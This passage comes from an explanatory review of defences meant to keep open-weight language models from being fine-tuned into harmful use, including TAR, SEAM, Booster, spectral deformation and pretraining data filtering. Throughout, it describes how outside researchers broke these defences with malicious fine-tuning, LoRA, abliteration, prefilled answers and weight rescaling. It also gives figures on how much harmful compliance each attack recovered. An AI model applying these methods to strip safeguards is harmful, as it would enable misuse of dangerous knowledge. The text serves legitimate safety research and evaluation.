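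The second model also struggled with harmless biology. Qi and colleagues asked 100 basic questions, such as what microbiology is, and measured the perplexity of the answers, meaning how badly an older language model, GPT-2, predicted them. Garbled text has higher perplexity. The score was 3.8 for the original Llama, 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the second. Removing the stray biology material closed the gap that the chat format had exposed, but it also made the model much worse at answering harmless biology questions.

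The last two rows of the table show that TAR's biosecurity training made the model more willing to help with other kinds of harm, perhaps because it overwrote some of the model's earlier safety training. Developers who combine defences risk the same effect, and a test that covered only weapons knowledge would miss it.

### Resistance or damage

Hossain and colleagues tested a TAR model that its developers had released. Of the five defended models, only this one had a worst score on StrongREJECT clearly lower than the undefended model's (0.76 against 0.88). After malicious tampering, it refused 38% of harmful requests, while the undefended model refused 10%. But before any attack, it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model and 10% for blind guessing.

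The refusal rate is the best evidence of real resistance. If TAR had only made the model less capable, the model would probably have answered harmful requests poorly rather than refused nearly four times as often. A grader may count some incoherent replies as refusals, so the evidence is not conclusive, but it suggests that the outer loop did part of what it was designed to do.

TAR's benefit is much smaller against an attacker who can choose the method. After the strongest attack, the TAR model's average score was 0.76. Since a refused request scores 0 and no answer can score above 1, the model must have answered at least 76% of the requests.

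Damage to the model probably explains much of the remaining difference. About 8 points of the fall on MMLU-Pro came from answers in the wrong format, and the other 19 or so from wrong answers. A model this damaged will also tend to give poorer harmful answers, which lowers its StrongREJECT score. But damage alone does not make a model safe. Two other defences in the same study cut Llama's MMLU-Pro accuracy to below 10%, and those models still averaged 0.70 or more after malicious attacks.

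None of these studies compared TAR with an undefended model that had lost the same amount of ability in some other way, which would be a fair test. Tamirisa and colleagues found that when TAR kept accuracy on hazardous questions low after an attack, general accuracy was also low, while many rival defences left general accuracy high. They argue that this is acceptable because preserving the model's abilities is then the attacker's problem. That is a fair point about an attacker, but an honest user whose data happened to include some of the protected material would face the same loss of general ability.

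Even real resistance would be of little use with such a large loss of ability. Few people would deploy a model that scores 18% when the undefended version scores 45%, and a criminal could download the undefended version and remove its safety training instead. The defence would start to matter if a developer could apply it to a model that had no equally capable undefended alternative and preserve most of the model's abilities. But the copies of TAR that Hossain and colleagues trained themselves showed little or no improvement under full-strength attacks.

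### Claimed steps and confirmed steps

In a 2025 review, Stephen Casper and colleagues described a gap between the thousands of fine-tuning steps that papers claim their defences resist and the several hundred that outside testers confirm. TAR fits this pattern. The first version of its paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but the revised version bases its claim on attacks of 500 steps, after outside testers found large variation at 1,000. RepNoise did worse, because its developers' own attacks could break it when the fine-tuning examples were in a different order.

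Resisting for several hundred steps is still an improvement, since an older unlearning method failed in under 20 steps when Tamirisa and colleagues ran the same attack on it and TAR. But the extra steps take an attacker little time, because Murphy and colleagues finished a whole training job on an open model in only about 15 minutes. The developer has to run far more training, as 750 iterations with 64 simulated steps each come to 48,000 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues found that simulating longer attacks made the resistance last longer, but each step added to the simulation has to run 750 times.

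A step count also means little unless the attack is specified. LoRA largely broke TAR in runs no longer than others it withstood, and a steadier version of full fine-tuning did the same at 1,000 steps. Qi and colleagues suggest that developers state what a defence withstands in the way that safe makers do. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and the rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts. By that standard, TAR's developers could claim resistance to 500 steps of full fine-tuning with settings close to those in its training, but they would have to list LoRA as an attack that defeats it.

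## Self-destructing models and other recent defences

TAR is designed to keep a safeguard working through an attack. Other recent defences are designed to make harmful training ruin the model, teach it less at each step, or fail altogether. All of them did well in their developers' tests, but outside researchers have since broken several, sometimes without training the model at all.

### How SEAM sets its trap

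Peter Henderson and colleagues proposed self-destructing models in 2023. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) turned the idea into SEAM, a method for large language models. If an attacker fine-tunes a SEAM model on harmful examples, the model is supposed to become useless for any task.

SEAM works on gradients. A gradient lists how fast a training loss rises as each weight increases, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If *g*ₐ is the gradient on harmful answers and *g*ᵦ the gradient on ordinary helpful ones, SEAM tries to lower the cosine of the angle between them:

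*L*(trap) = *g*ₐ · *g*ᵦ / (‖*g*ₐ‖ ‖*g*ᵦ‖)

Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradients of its harmful and ordinary losses are *g*ₐ = (3, 4) and *g*ᵦ = (4, 3). The cosine of the angle between them is 24/25 = 0.96. At a learning rate of 0.01, an attacker's first step changes the weights by (−0.03, −0.04). This lowers the harmful loss by about 0.25 and the ordinary loss by about 0.24, so the step does not worsen the model's ordinary performance.

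Now suppose SEAM has moved the weights to a point where *g*ₐ is still (3, 4) but *g*ᵦ is (0, −5), so their cosine is −0.8. The same step still lowers the harmful loss by 0.25, but it raises the ordinary loss by 0.20, and further steps keep raising it as long as the gradients stay opposed.

The full loss has two more terms:

*L* = *L*(unlearn) + α × *L*(refuse) + β × *L*(trap)

*L*(unlearn) makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers, so an attacker needs more fine-tuning steps and does more damage to the model. *L*(refuse) trains the model to refuse the same requests. Without *L*(refuse), the model's general ability fell almost to the level of guessing.

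Lowering the cosine exactly would require the second derivatives of the losses, which is impractical with billions of weights. Wang and colleagues instead move the weights a small distance ε in a chosen direction δ and measure the gradient again:

change in *g* along δ ≈ [*g*(θ + εδ) − *g*(θ)] / ε

The estimate is inaccurate if ε is too large and dominated by rounding errors if ε is too small. In the paper's tests, a poorly chosen ε in either direction damaged the model before any attack or weakened the trap.

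### SEAM in its developers' tests

Wang and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B with 1,000 harmful examples at five learning rates. The table shows their results, averaged over 20 runs of each attack. Harmfulness is a classifier's average rating, from 0 to 100, and ability is average accuracy on four general tests.

| Attack | Plain model, harmfulness | Plain model, ability | SEAM, harmfulness | SEAM, ability |
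|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 51.6 | 5.0 | 50.8 |
| Weakest | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| Second | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| Third | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| Fourth | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| Strongest | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

After the two strongest attacks, the SEAM model scored little better than chance on the ability tests and answered harmful requests with strings of common words and punctuation. The trap term seems to be responsible. When the researchers cut β to a hundredth of its usual value, the fourth attack gave a harmfulness score of 67.5 and left ability at 47.3, close to the plain model's result.

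SEAM barely affected benign fine-tuning on sentiment, news and maths tasks. Before any attack, it lowered Llama-2-7B's general ability score by less than a point, but it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's from 61.5 to 55.2.

Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 while its ability stays above 30. They report that none of their main attacks on Llama-2-7B met both conditions, but some of their other results do. One attack left the SEAM version of Llama 3.2 3B at 17.5 for harmfulness and 40.4 for ability, and another left the SEAM version of Llama 3.1 8B at 12.6 and 35.5. Without SEAM, the same attacks raised the models' harmfulness to 77 and 78, so SEAM still helped a great deal.

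The researchers also tried several adaptive attacks: mixing harmful examples with harmless ones, penalising the loss of general ability, training for longer at gentler settings and trying to reverse the trap. Some of these fell just short of the threshold for success. For instance, mixed data brought harmfulness to 9.5 and left ability at 50.8. That is still a good result for SEAM, since the plain model's harmfulness reached 76.6. Wang and colleagues leave attacks designed to get around the trap for later research.

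Further training could not repair a destroyed model either. Fifty passes through 10,000 examples raised its ability only from 24.5 to 25.8 at best. This has limited importance because an attacker can go back to the original download and try again. Self-destruction ruins only one attempt, so the defence has to hold against every later one too.

### How Booster weakens each harmful step

Booster is simpler than SEAM and assumes a weaker attacker. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, designed it for providers that fine-tune models on customers' data, some of which may be harmful. During safety training, it minimises

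*f*(*w*) + λ × [*h*(*w*) − *h*(*w*′)]

*f* is the ordinary loss on refusals, *h* is the loss on harmful answers, *w* is the current weights and *w*′ is the weights after one simulated step of harmful training. The bracket measures how much the model would learn from that step. If λ is 5, a step that would lower the harmful loss from 2.0 to 1.5 gives a penalty of 2.5, and one that would lower it only to 1.9 gives a penalty of 0.5. TAR instead simulates many steps and penalises the state they lead to.

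Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful, and measured the share of unsafe answers. With ordinary supervised safety training, the share was 33.7% for Llama-2-7B, 64.3% for Gemma-2-9B and 25.5% for Qwen2-7B. Booster lowered these shares to 8.3%, 11.2% and 1.6%.

More harmful data weakened the protection. When a fifth of the examples were harmful, the share of harmful outputs from Llama with Booster rose to 25.5%. With 2,500 examples, a tenth of them harmful, it reached 50.9%, versus 75.3% without Booster. Booster slows the learning of harmful behaviour but doesn't stop it, as one would expect from its loss function. A fine-tuning provider can limit how much harmful data gets through and how long training lasts, but the developer of an open-weight model can do neither.

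### Reshaping the weights to slow training

Spectral deformation leaves a model's answers almost unchanged but makes any further training unstable. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and proves that a capable attacker can undo it. The lead author, Domenic Rosati, also led the work on RepNoise.

The method relies on curvature, which is how sharply the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. If *L* is an upper limit on the curvature, *d* the distance to the best weights and ε the error an attacker will accept, then the best method that uses only gradients is guaranteed to get there in about

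√(2*Ld*² / ε) steps

Raising *L* by a factor of 10,000 therefore raises this number by a factor of 100. The formula assumes a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, and the loss of a real language model fits this description only approximately at best. But in either case, an attacker on a sharply curved loss must take tiny steps or overshoot.

A developer can raise the curvature without changing the model's answers. Suppose a model has one weight and computes *y* = 2*x*. Adding 0.0001 to the weight changes the output by 0.005%. The developer can rewrite the model as *y* = 0.0001 × 20,000 × *x*, which gives the same output. But adding 0.0001 to the small weight now doubles the output. If an attacker takes steps small enough to be safe for that weight, the steps may be too small to affect the others.

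Spectral deformation does this to whole matrices. In a few layers, it multiplies the largest singular values, which measure how far a matrix stretches its input in particular directions. It then adds layers that shrink the result back. Scores on general tests changed by at most one point, even with a multiplier of a billion.

Rosati and colleagues tested ten earlier defences of Llama-3.1-8B by training it to recover its knowledge of hazardous biology. Every defended model exceeded 60% accuracy at one or more of five learning rates. TAR resisted for 510 steps at the lowest rate but for only 66 to 126 steps at the other four. Circuit breakers lasted between 23 and 300 steps. With spectral deformation at a multiplier of 10,000, training ruined the model within about 10 steps at all five rates. The same multiplier also worked against LoRA fine-tuning of gpt-oss-20B.

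The multiplier has to be large enough to make training unstable. For harmful fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B, a multiplier of 10,000 did not reliably wreck the model, and only a million did so in every run. A multiplier that is too small can speed up an attack, because it still makes the gradients larger.

The defence has a serious drawback because it blocks all fine-tuning, including legitimate fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues recommend methods of this kind for preventing accidental loss of safety. But a company that downloaded such a model could not fine-tune it for its own work, and being able to do so is a main reason to choose an open-weight model.

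#### What it costs to undo

The proof assumes the attacker knows how the defence works. If the largest singular value in the model is *M*, the attacker can reduce it to *M*^(1/*k*) by adding at most *k* − 1 layers for each existing one. For example, if *M* is a billion and *k* is 4, the largest singular value falls to about 178. The defender can freely multiply *M* by a thousand, but the attacker can offset this with only a few more layers for each existing one.

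In an experiment with one reshaped layer and a multiplier of a billion, adding three layers was enough to undo the defence, and the model then relearned the biology in 30 steps. The attack takes more compute when every layer is reshaped. For a model with 360 million parameters and a multiplier of 10 million, undoing the defence took about ten times as many parameters, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. This might deter a hobbyist with a large model, but not a well-funded group.

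Rosati and colleagues also show that, under common assumptions about how networks are built, a defence can raise curvature without limit only through the weight matrices. The same attack should therefore work against any defence that slows training by raising curvature. They conclude that such methods cannot guarantee security against a motivated attacker.

### Seven defences retrained for TamperBench

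Some released models may be poor examples of the defences they use, so Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves. They used the developers' default settings for each defence on Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, then ran the same attacks on the resulting 21 models.

The seven defences included Booster, TAR and CRL, which extends circuit breakers. The other four were SDD, which tries to make a model's answers deteriorate under harmful training, much like SEAM (not one of the seven); T-Vaccine, which trains selected layers to withstand disturbed activations; RSN-Tune, which adjusts the neurons most involved in safety; and CTRL, which rewrites the training data.

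None of these defences withstood the full set of attacks. After malicious attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the average StrongREJECT scores for Booster, RSN-Tune and SDD were within 0.04 of the undefended models' scores, as they were for CRL. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

CTRL and T-Vaccine also failed to protect the Llama models, and reduced their MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09. CTRL's rewriting may not have caused the drop, because a model that Hossain and colleagues trained on the same data mixture without the rewriting scored only 0.03. CTRL might do less damage with better settings, but that would not make the models more resistant.

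Default settings could put a defence at a disadvantage, especially one designed for a weaker attacker. Hossain and colleagues therefore searched for better settings for Booster and for another implementation of TAR, using a weakened LoRA attack with a short training run and only 2% harmful data. The tuned defences did better against this attack:

| Defence and model | Weakened attack, before | Weakened attack, after |
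|---|---|---|
| Booster, Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Booster, Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| TAR, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.22 |

Tuning also reduced the loss of ability in five of six cases. But under the full-strength LoRA attack, every version, tuned or not, scored at least 0.82.

Booster's result on Qwen3-8B fits Huang and colleagues' own finding that Booster works when harmful data are scarce. The result would be good for a company whose training data accidentally included a few harmful examples, but for an open-weight release the score of 0.82 or more matters most.

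### Attacks that need no training

SEAM, Booster and spectral deformation try to interfere with gradient-based training, which an attacker may not need. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested SEAM and TAR against abliteration and against prefilling, in which the attacker supplies the first words of a compliant answer.

The two-weight example suggests why abliteration can avoid SEAM's trap. The harmful gradient was (3, 4) and the ordinary one (0, −5). The trap works on a step that follows the harmful gradient and so changes both weights. An edit that lowers only the first weight by 0.05 would reduce the harmful loss by 0.15 and leave the ordinary loss unchanged. Abliteration doesn't use gradients to find its edit, but it too can move the weights in a direction where SEAM hasn't made ordinary performance worse.

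Kuo and colleagues trained their own SEAM and TAR models and attacked them with requests from BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions. The table shows the percentage of requests that drew a harmful answer. The last three models have 1 to 2 billion parameters.

| Model | Attack | Plain | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 13 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Abliteration | 85 | 73 | 26 |
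| Llama 3.1 8B | Abliteration and prefilling | 86 | 73 | 28 |
| Small Llama | None | 15 | 0 | 4 |
| Small Llama | Abliteration | 68 | 23 | 16 |
| Small Llama | Abliteration and prefilling | 80 | 75 | 11 |
| Small Qwen | None | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| Small Qwen | Abliteration | 70 | 16 | 26 |
| Small Qwen | Abliteration and prefilling | 68 | 63 | 30 |
| Small Gemma | None | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Small Gemma | Abliteration | 93 | 80 | 76 |
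| Small Gemma | Abliteration and prefilling | 96 | 76 | 66 |

SEAM seems to protect the small Llama and Qwen models fairly well against abliteration alone. Adding a prefilled opening raises the figures from 23% to 75% for Llama and from 16% to 63% for Qwen. A developer who tested each attack separately could easily miss this weakness.

Gemma was the easiest of the small models to abliterate, with or without a defence. This is a reason to be cautious about its refusals, but the result comes from one very small model, and Gemma did comparatively well under the GRPO attacks.

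These percentages apply to a persistent attacker. Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 versions of the edit on each 8B model and counted a request as answered if any version worked. When they chose a single version in advance using a separate set of requests, it succeeded on 58% of BeaverTails requests for SEAM and 6% for TAR.

The attacker also keeps nearly all of the model's ability. Abliteration lowered the SEAM model's MMLU score only from 63.0% to 61.5%, so it did not trigger the collapse that harmful fine-tuning is supposed to cause. Wang and colleagues had found the same weakness in their own test, where abliteration succeeded 99% of the time on plain Llama-2-7B and 98% of the time on the SEAM version.

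#### How far to trust TAR's lower figures

TAR did best in most of these comparisons, but the paper's figures for it are inconsistent. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, abliteration of the 8B TAR model succeeds 62% of the time in the main results and 68% in two later tables that describe the same search. On HarmBench, the figures are 33% and 77%. The model complied with 29% of HarmBench requests before any attack, so abliteration either hardly affected it or more than doubled its compliance, depending on which figure is correct.

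The BeaverTails result also depends on how the researchers measured it. In a later experiment with a different judge and held-out BeaverTails requests, abliteration succeeded on 83% of requests against TAR, 98% against SEAM and 99% against the plain model. TAR still resisted the attack better than SEAM, but 83% is a poor result for a safeguard. TAR also lowered the 8B model's MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4%.

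The same experiment included a fine-tuning attack in which a tenth of the data was harmful. It succeeded 76.6% of the time on the plain model, 73.4% on SEAM and 50.4% on TAR. SEAM did much worse here than in its developers' own tests with mixed data. Kuo and colleagues used a newer Llama model and trained SEAM on a different collection of harmful answers, so their version may be weaker. Or SEAM's trap may work mainly on data like those used to set it. Outside testers have not yet confirmed that SEAM resists fine-tuning.

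### Training against abliteration

Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which applies TAR's basic idea to a different attack. During training, ART abliterates a copy of the model, measures how well the copy predicts harmful answers, and changes the original weights so that an abliterated copy would predict those answers less well. A second loss term trains the original model to give safe answers.

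On the small Gemma model, ART lowered abliteration's success from 93% to 49% for the plain version, from 80% to 64% for SEAM and from 76% to 55% for TAR. It also made the plain version refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

On Llama 3.1 8B, ART alone cut abliteration's success rate from 99% to 65% but did nothing against fine-tuning. Adding TAR, the best combination tested, reduced fine-tuning's success rate to 43% and left abliteration's at 67%, so an attacker using abliteration would still get harmful answers to two-thirds of requests. The tests used the same kind of abliteration that ART was trained against, and a different kind might succeed more often.

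Researchers have reported larger gains from other defences. Wang and colleagues gave a SEAM model extra training on long, varied refusals that give an explanation before declining, and abliteration's success rate fell from 98% to 36%. According to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, another team planted decoy directions in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and cut the success rate of a public abliteration tool from 88.7% to 18%. Both methods are meant to make the refusal direction harder to find or remove, so they may not help against newer tools that remove refusals without looking for a direction.

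*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* uses one of those newer tools in its comparison of older and newer releases. After refusal directions were removed, newer releases retained between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more refusal than their predecessors. With the tool that does not use directions, the range was from 26 points less to 34 points more. Only the increase in Ai2's OLMo family, under direction-based removal, clearly exceeded the variation between runs. Gemma's apparent improvement came from requests for malicious code and reversed on public request sets. A newer release is therefore not necessarily more resistant, and a family's rank can depend on the tool and the test questions.

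### What a claim of resistance to fine-tuning leaves out

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, also tested tampering that needs no training. The study covered the ordinary Qwen3.5-9B, a 1.7B model with safety built into its pretraining, and a 1B Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard. One attack combined a malicious standing instruction with a prefilled answer, and the other removed refusal from the model's activations. Both attacks substantially increased harmful answers, including in models with safeguards against harmful fine-tuning. The study recommends that developers test prompts, activations and weights before release.

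If SEAM stopped every fine-tuning attack on Llama 3.1 8B but resisted abliteration no better than the version Kuo and colleagues tested, an attacker could still use abliteration to get harmful answers to 73% of the BeaverTails requests, without training the model. A developer who claims only that a model resists fine-tuning has therefore said little about how easily someone could misuse it. A useful claim would also cover abliteration, prefilling and combinations of the two, and include how much ability the model keeps after each attack.

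A defence that resists only fine-tuning is more useful in a closed model, where customers cannot use abliteration and the provider can refuse prefilled answers. Booster might work well there alongside the provider's other controls.

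## Models that never learned the dangerous material: Deep Ignorance, gpt-oss and Inkling

Circuit breakers, TAR and SEAM try to stop an attacker from using knowledge a model already has. A developer can instead leave dangerous material out of the pretraining data, so an attacker who removes the model's refusals gains little. Filtered models have withstood far more fine-tuning than models with circuit breakers. But filtering reduces only some kinds of harm, and an attacker can still put the missing information in a prompt or try to teach it to the model.

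Models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Removing refusals only makes this knowledge available, so an attacker gains more from a model that knows more.

If an attacker removes their refusals, a model pretrained on the relevant papers may give a working method for growing a dangerous microbe, while a model that never saw them may give an equally fluent answer with the important steps wrong. Both answers could get a high StrongREJECT score, because the score does not depend on whether an answer is true. Researchers who study filtering therefore mostly test a model's knowledge rather than its compliance.

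### Which harms filtering can reduce

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) distinguish knowledge, such as precise scientific facts that appear in only a small part of the training data, from propensities, such as writing toxic text or going along with harmful requests. They think filtering the training data can durably keep a model from acquiring such knowledge, but not such propensities. A model that has never read a threatening letter can still write one, because it has learned from other text how letters work and what frightens people.

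Experiments by other teams support the distinction. Two teams filtered toxic and other harmful text from their pretraining data. After safety training, their models were sometimes easier to attack with prompts than unfiltered ones. Both teams suggested that a model may have to understand harmful behaviour in order to avoid it. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned one team's models, the filtered versions were not consistently more resistant than the unfiltered ones.

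That doesn't seem to hold for specialised knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from models' pretraining data and then trained the models to refuse medical questions. These models learned to refuse such questions better than an unfiltered model did.

Filtering therefore works better against biological and chemical weapons than against harassment, fraud or propaganda. Hacking is harder to classify because it requires some specialised facts but also general programming skill, which few developers would want to remove.

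### How Deep Ignorance filtered its data

O'Brien and colleagues, mainly at the research group EleutherAI and UK AISI, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The models had the same design and trained on the same amount of text, but for some of them that text was filtered.

The filter has up to two stages. For the first, a Llama model extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific papers on biology that could help someone make a weapon. A program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms. This quick check cleared more than 90% of the documents. In the second stage, a small language model trained on labelled examples classified each flagged document as one to keep or remove.

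A gardening article that used "pathogen" and another listed term while discussing tomato blight would fail the first stage, but the second would probably let it through. A developer can skip the second stage to be safer, at the cost of losing many harmless documents. The researchers tried both approaches:

| Version | Removed from main pretraining data | Removed from final-stage data |
|---|---|---|
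| Strong filter | 8.42% of documents (first stage only) | 9.36% of documents (first stage only) |
| Weak filter | 8.42% of documents (first stage only) | 4.96% of documents (both stages) |

The main pretraining data came to 500 billion tokens. The final stage used another 50 billion, with more scientific and instructional text. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

### What the filtered models withstood

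O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-bio, the multiple-choice biology test that earlier studies had used on TAR and circuit breakers. They found that always picking the longest option scores 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version with 1,076 questions, which measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing it the options together.

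Before any attack, the filtered models scored close to chance on the harder version. Circuit breakers did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice version and slightly worse on the harder one. Neither defence noticeably reduced general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

The main attack fine-tuned each model for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens on the papers that had supplied the key terms. Two of the four runs used LoRA, which had largely broken TAR, and the other two used full fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with circuit breakers, alone or combined with LAT. They did not test TAR because it took a lot of compute and earlier teams had found that it damaged models.

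The difference between the defences was even clearer after fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, which quickly undid the circuit breakers but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. This is strong evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, since ordinary articles could bring back a hidden ability but were unlikely to teach virology. RepNoise and TAR had both failed similar tests.

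Filtering did worse against an attack that altered the model's internal activations, which was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice questions. The attack failed on the harder version of the questions, so the researchers suspect that it helped the models guess among the options rather than recall biology. Circuit breakers with LAT resisted it better than filtering did on the multiple-choice version. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model made it more resistant to this attack and to prompts containing solved examples.

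O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching the model false biology, but found no convincing benefit. They had another model rewrite the papers with errors and mixed the results into the final training stage. This seemed to slow later attacks slightly, but it often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps because text that sounded like biology helped them guess.

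The models in these experiments are small and weak for their size. The researchers trained them only until the unfiltered one passed 50% on WMDP-bio, and did not train any of them as chatbots. The results therefore show that filtering can work on a modest model with limited knowledge of biology. A much larger model might work out missing facts from the biology that remains in its training data, which this study could not test.

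### When the information is in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information given in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. An expert could answer the questions from memory, and anyone could answer them by reading the abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Models with circuit breakers did poorly even with the abstract, because circuit breakers disrupt how a model processes text on these subjects, including text in the prompt.

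Combining the two defences therefore protects against more attacks, but none of the models withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract. Fine-tuning presumably removed the circuit breakers, and the abstract provided the information that the filter had kept out of the training data.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model may add little. That is a fair argument when a single abstract answers the question, but it is less reassuring when the model can search for dozens of papers, explain them to a novice and find the mistakes in the novice's plan, because reading alone would not provide that help.

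The same weakness could be useful in a closed model. A provider could give vetted biologists a version that can look up sensitive papers, and give everyone else the filtered model without that access.

### Larger effects and finer filters

Other teams have since filtered pretraining data with broadly similar results. In August 2025, Anthropic trained pairs of models with and without material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered performance on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% in relative terms and preserved useful abilities. Anthropic's most accurate classifier required too much compute to run on all the pretraining data, so it used a much smaller one that was nearly as accurate.

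Rathi and Radford studied how the effect changes with model size, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They also compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens. If a politician's biography has one paragraph about treatment for a heart condition, a document filter has to keep or discard the whole biography, while a token filter can hide just that paragraph.

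For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering did less damage than document filtering to related knowledge, such as biology. Its effect also grew with scale. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored at about the level of guessing. Token filtering was also ten times as robust to fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method.

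These results suggest that filtering will keep working as models grow, but a model with 1.8 billion parameters is far smaller than current open-weight releases. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes filtering as one of the most durable defences, but says researchers do not yet know which training text produces which abilities. Developers who cannot tell which documents matter have to either remove many harmless ones or let some harmful ones through.

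### A challenge to the fine-tuning results

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the apparent durability of the Deep Ignorance models depends on the particular way their weights express what they compute. Rosati had earlier helped develop spectral deformation, which slows training by rescaling weights without changing a model's answers. The team used a similar idea to speed up an attack on a filtered model.

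Language models calculate how much attention to give each earlier word by multiplying numbers called queries and keys. Suppose a query weight is 2 and a key weight is 3, so their product is 6. Doubling the query weight and halving the key weight gives 4 × 1.5, which is also 6, so the model behaves exactly as before. But training changes each weight in proportion to the other. A training step of size 0.01 that lowers the product reduces it by about 0.01 × (2² + 3²) = 0.13 in the original model and by about 0.01 × (4² + 1.5²) = 0.18 in the rescaled one, so the rescaled model learns faster from the same step.

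Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the strongly filtered and unfiltered Deep Ignorance models on WMDP-bio for 293 steps, three times each. The table shows average final accuracy and the median number of steps before accuracy on the training questions first reached 60%.

| Model | Weights | Training questions | Held-out questions | Steps to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | As released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
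| Unfiltered | Rescaled to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | As released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered | Rescaled to learn quickly | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

With rescaling, the filtered model learned the training questions as quickly as the unfiltered one. The slowed unfiltered model looked more resistant than the filtered model as released, so the number of steps a model withstands is poor evidence that it lacks information. The researchers also built a simple mathematical model that contains no information about the answers and still learns them in one step, because the attacker's data supply all it needs.

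The researchers conclude that filtering may contribute little or nothing to tamper resistance, but their experiment doesn't show this. An attacker could also rescale the unfiltered model to learn faster, so a fair test would compare the fastest version of each. The main comparison used the unfiltered model as released, and it still did 6 points better on held-out questions, though the gap is uncertain with only three runs each. The attack used plain gradient descent, and the researchers acknowledge that other training methods need their own analysis. The attack was also much shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original study.

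Training directly on exam questions may also teach a model to guess well. If the held-out questions resemble the full WMDP-bio set, a model that had only learned to pick the longest option would score about 46%, as the filtered model did. The result is a good reason to distrust step counts and to repeat the original attack with rescaled weights, but it doesn't show that the filtered model already contained the biology knowledge. Rescaling also wouldn't explain why fine-tuning on encyclopedia text restored the ability in models with circuit breakers but not in filtered ones.

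### gpt-oss and malicious fine-tuning as a release test

OpenAI filtered some of the pretraining data for its two gpt-oss models. Before release, it attacked the larger one using what Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They wanted to know how dangerous a capable attacker could make the model, not how hard it was to attack.

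OpenAI removed harmful material, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from gpt-oss's training data with filters it had built for GPT-4o. It also cut several biology datasets to about half their size. Halving these datasets is milder than the filtering in Deep Ignorance, since half the material remains.

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. With little tuning, refusals fell to nearly 0% and the model kept its general ability. OpenAI's safety training therefore barely resisted an attack by its own researchers. Training on a single request later removed most of the smaller model's refusals.

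The researchers then trained two versions, one to be as good as possible at biology, with access to a web browser, and the other at hacking. They compared these with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

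| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open models or experts |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten know-how in biology | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek, worse than experts |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | About equal to all three open models, better than experts |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab protocols | Worse | Clearly better than the open models |
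| Four outside biology tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek with browsing |
| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
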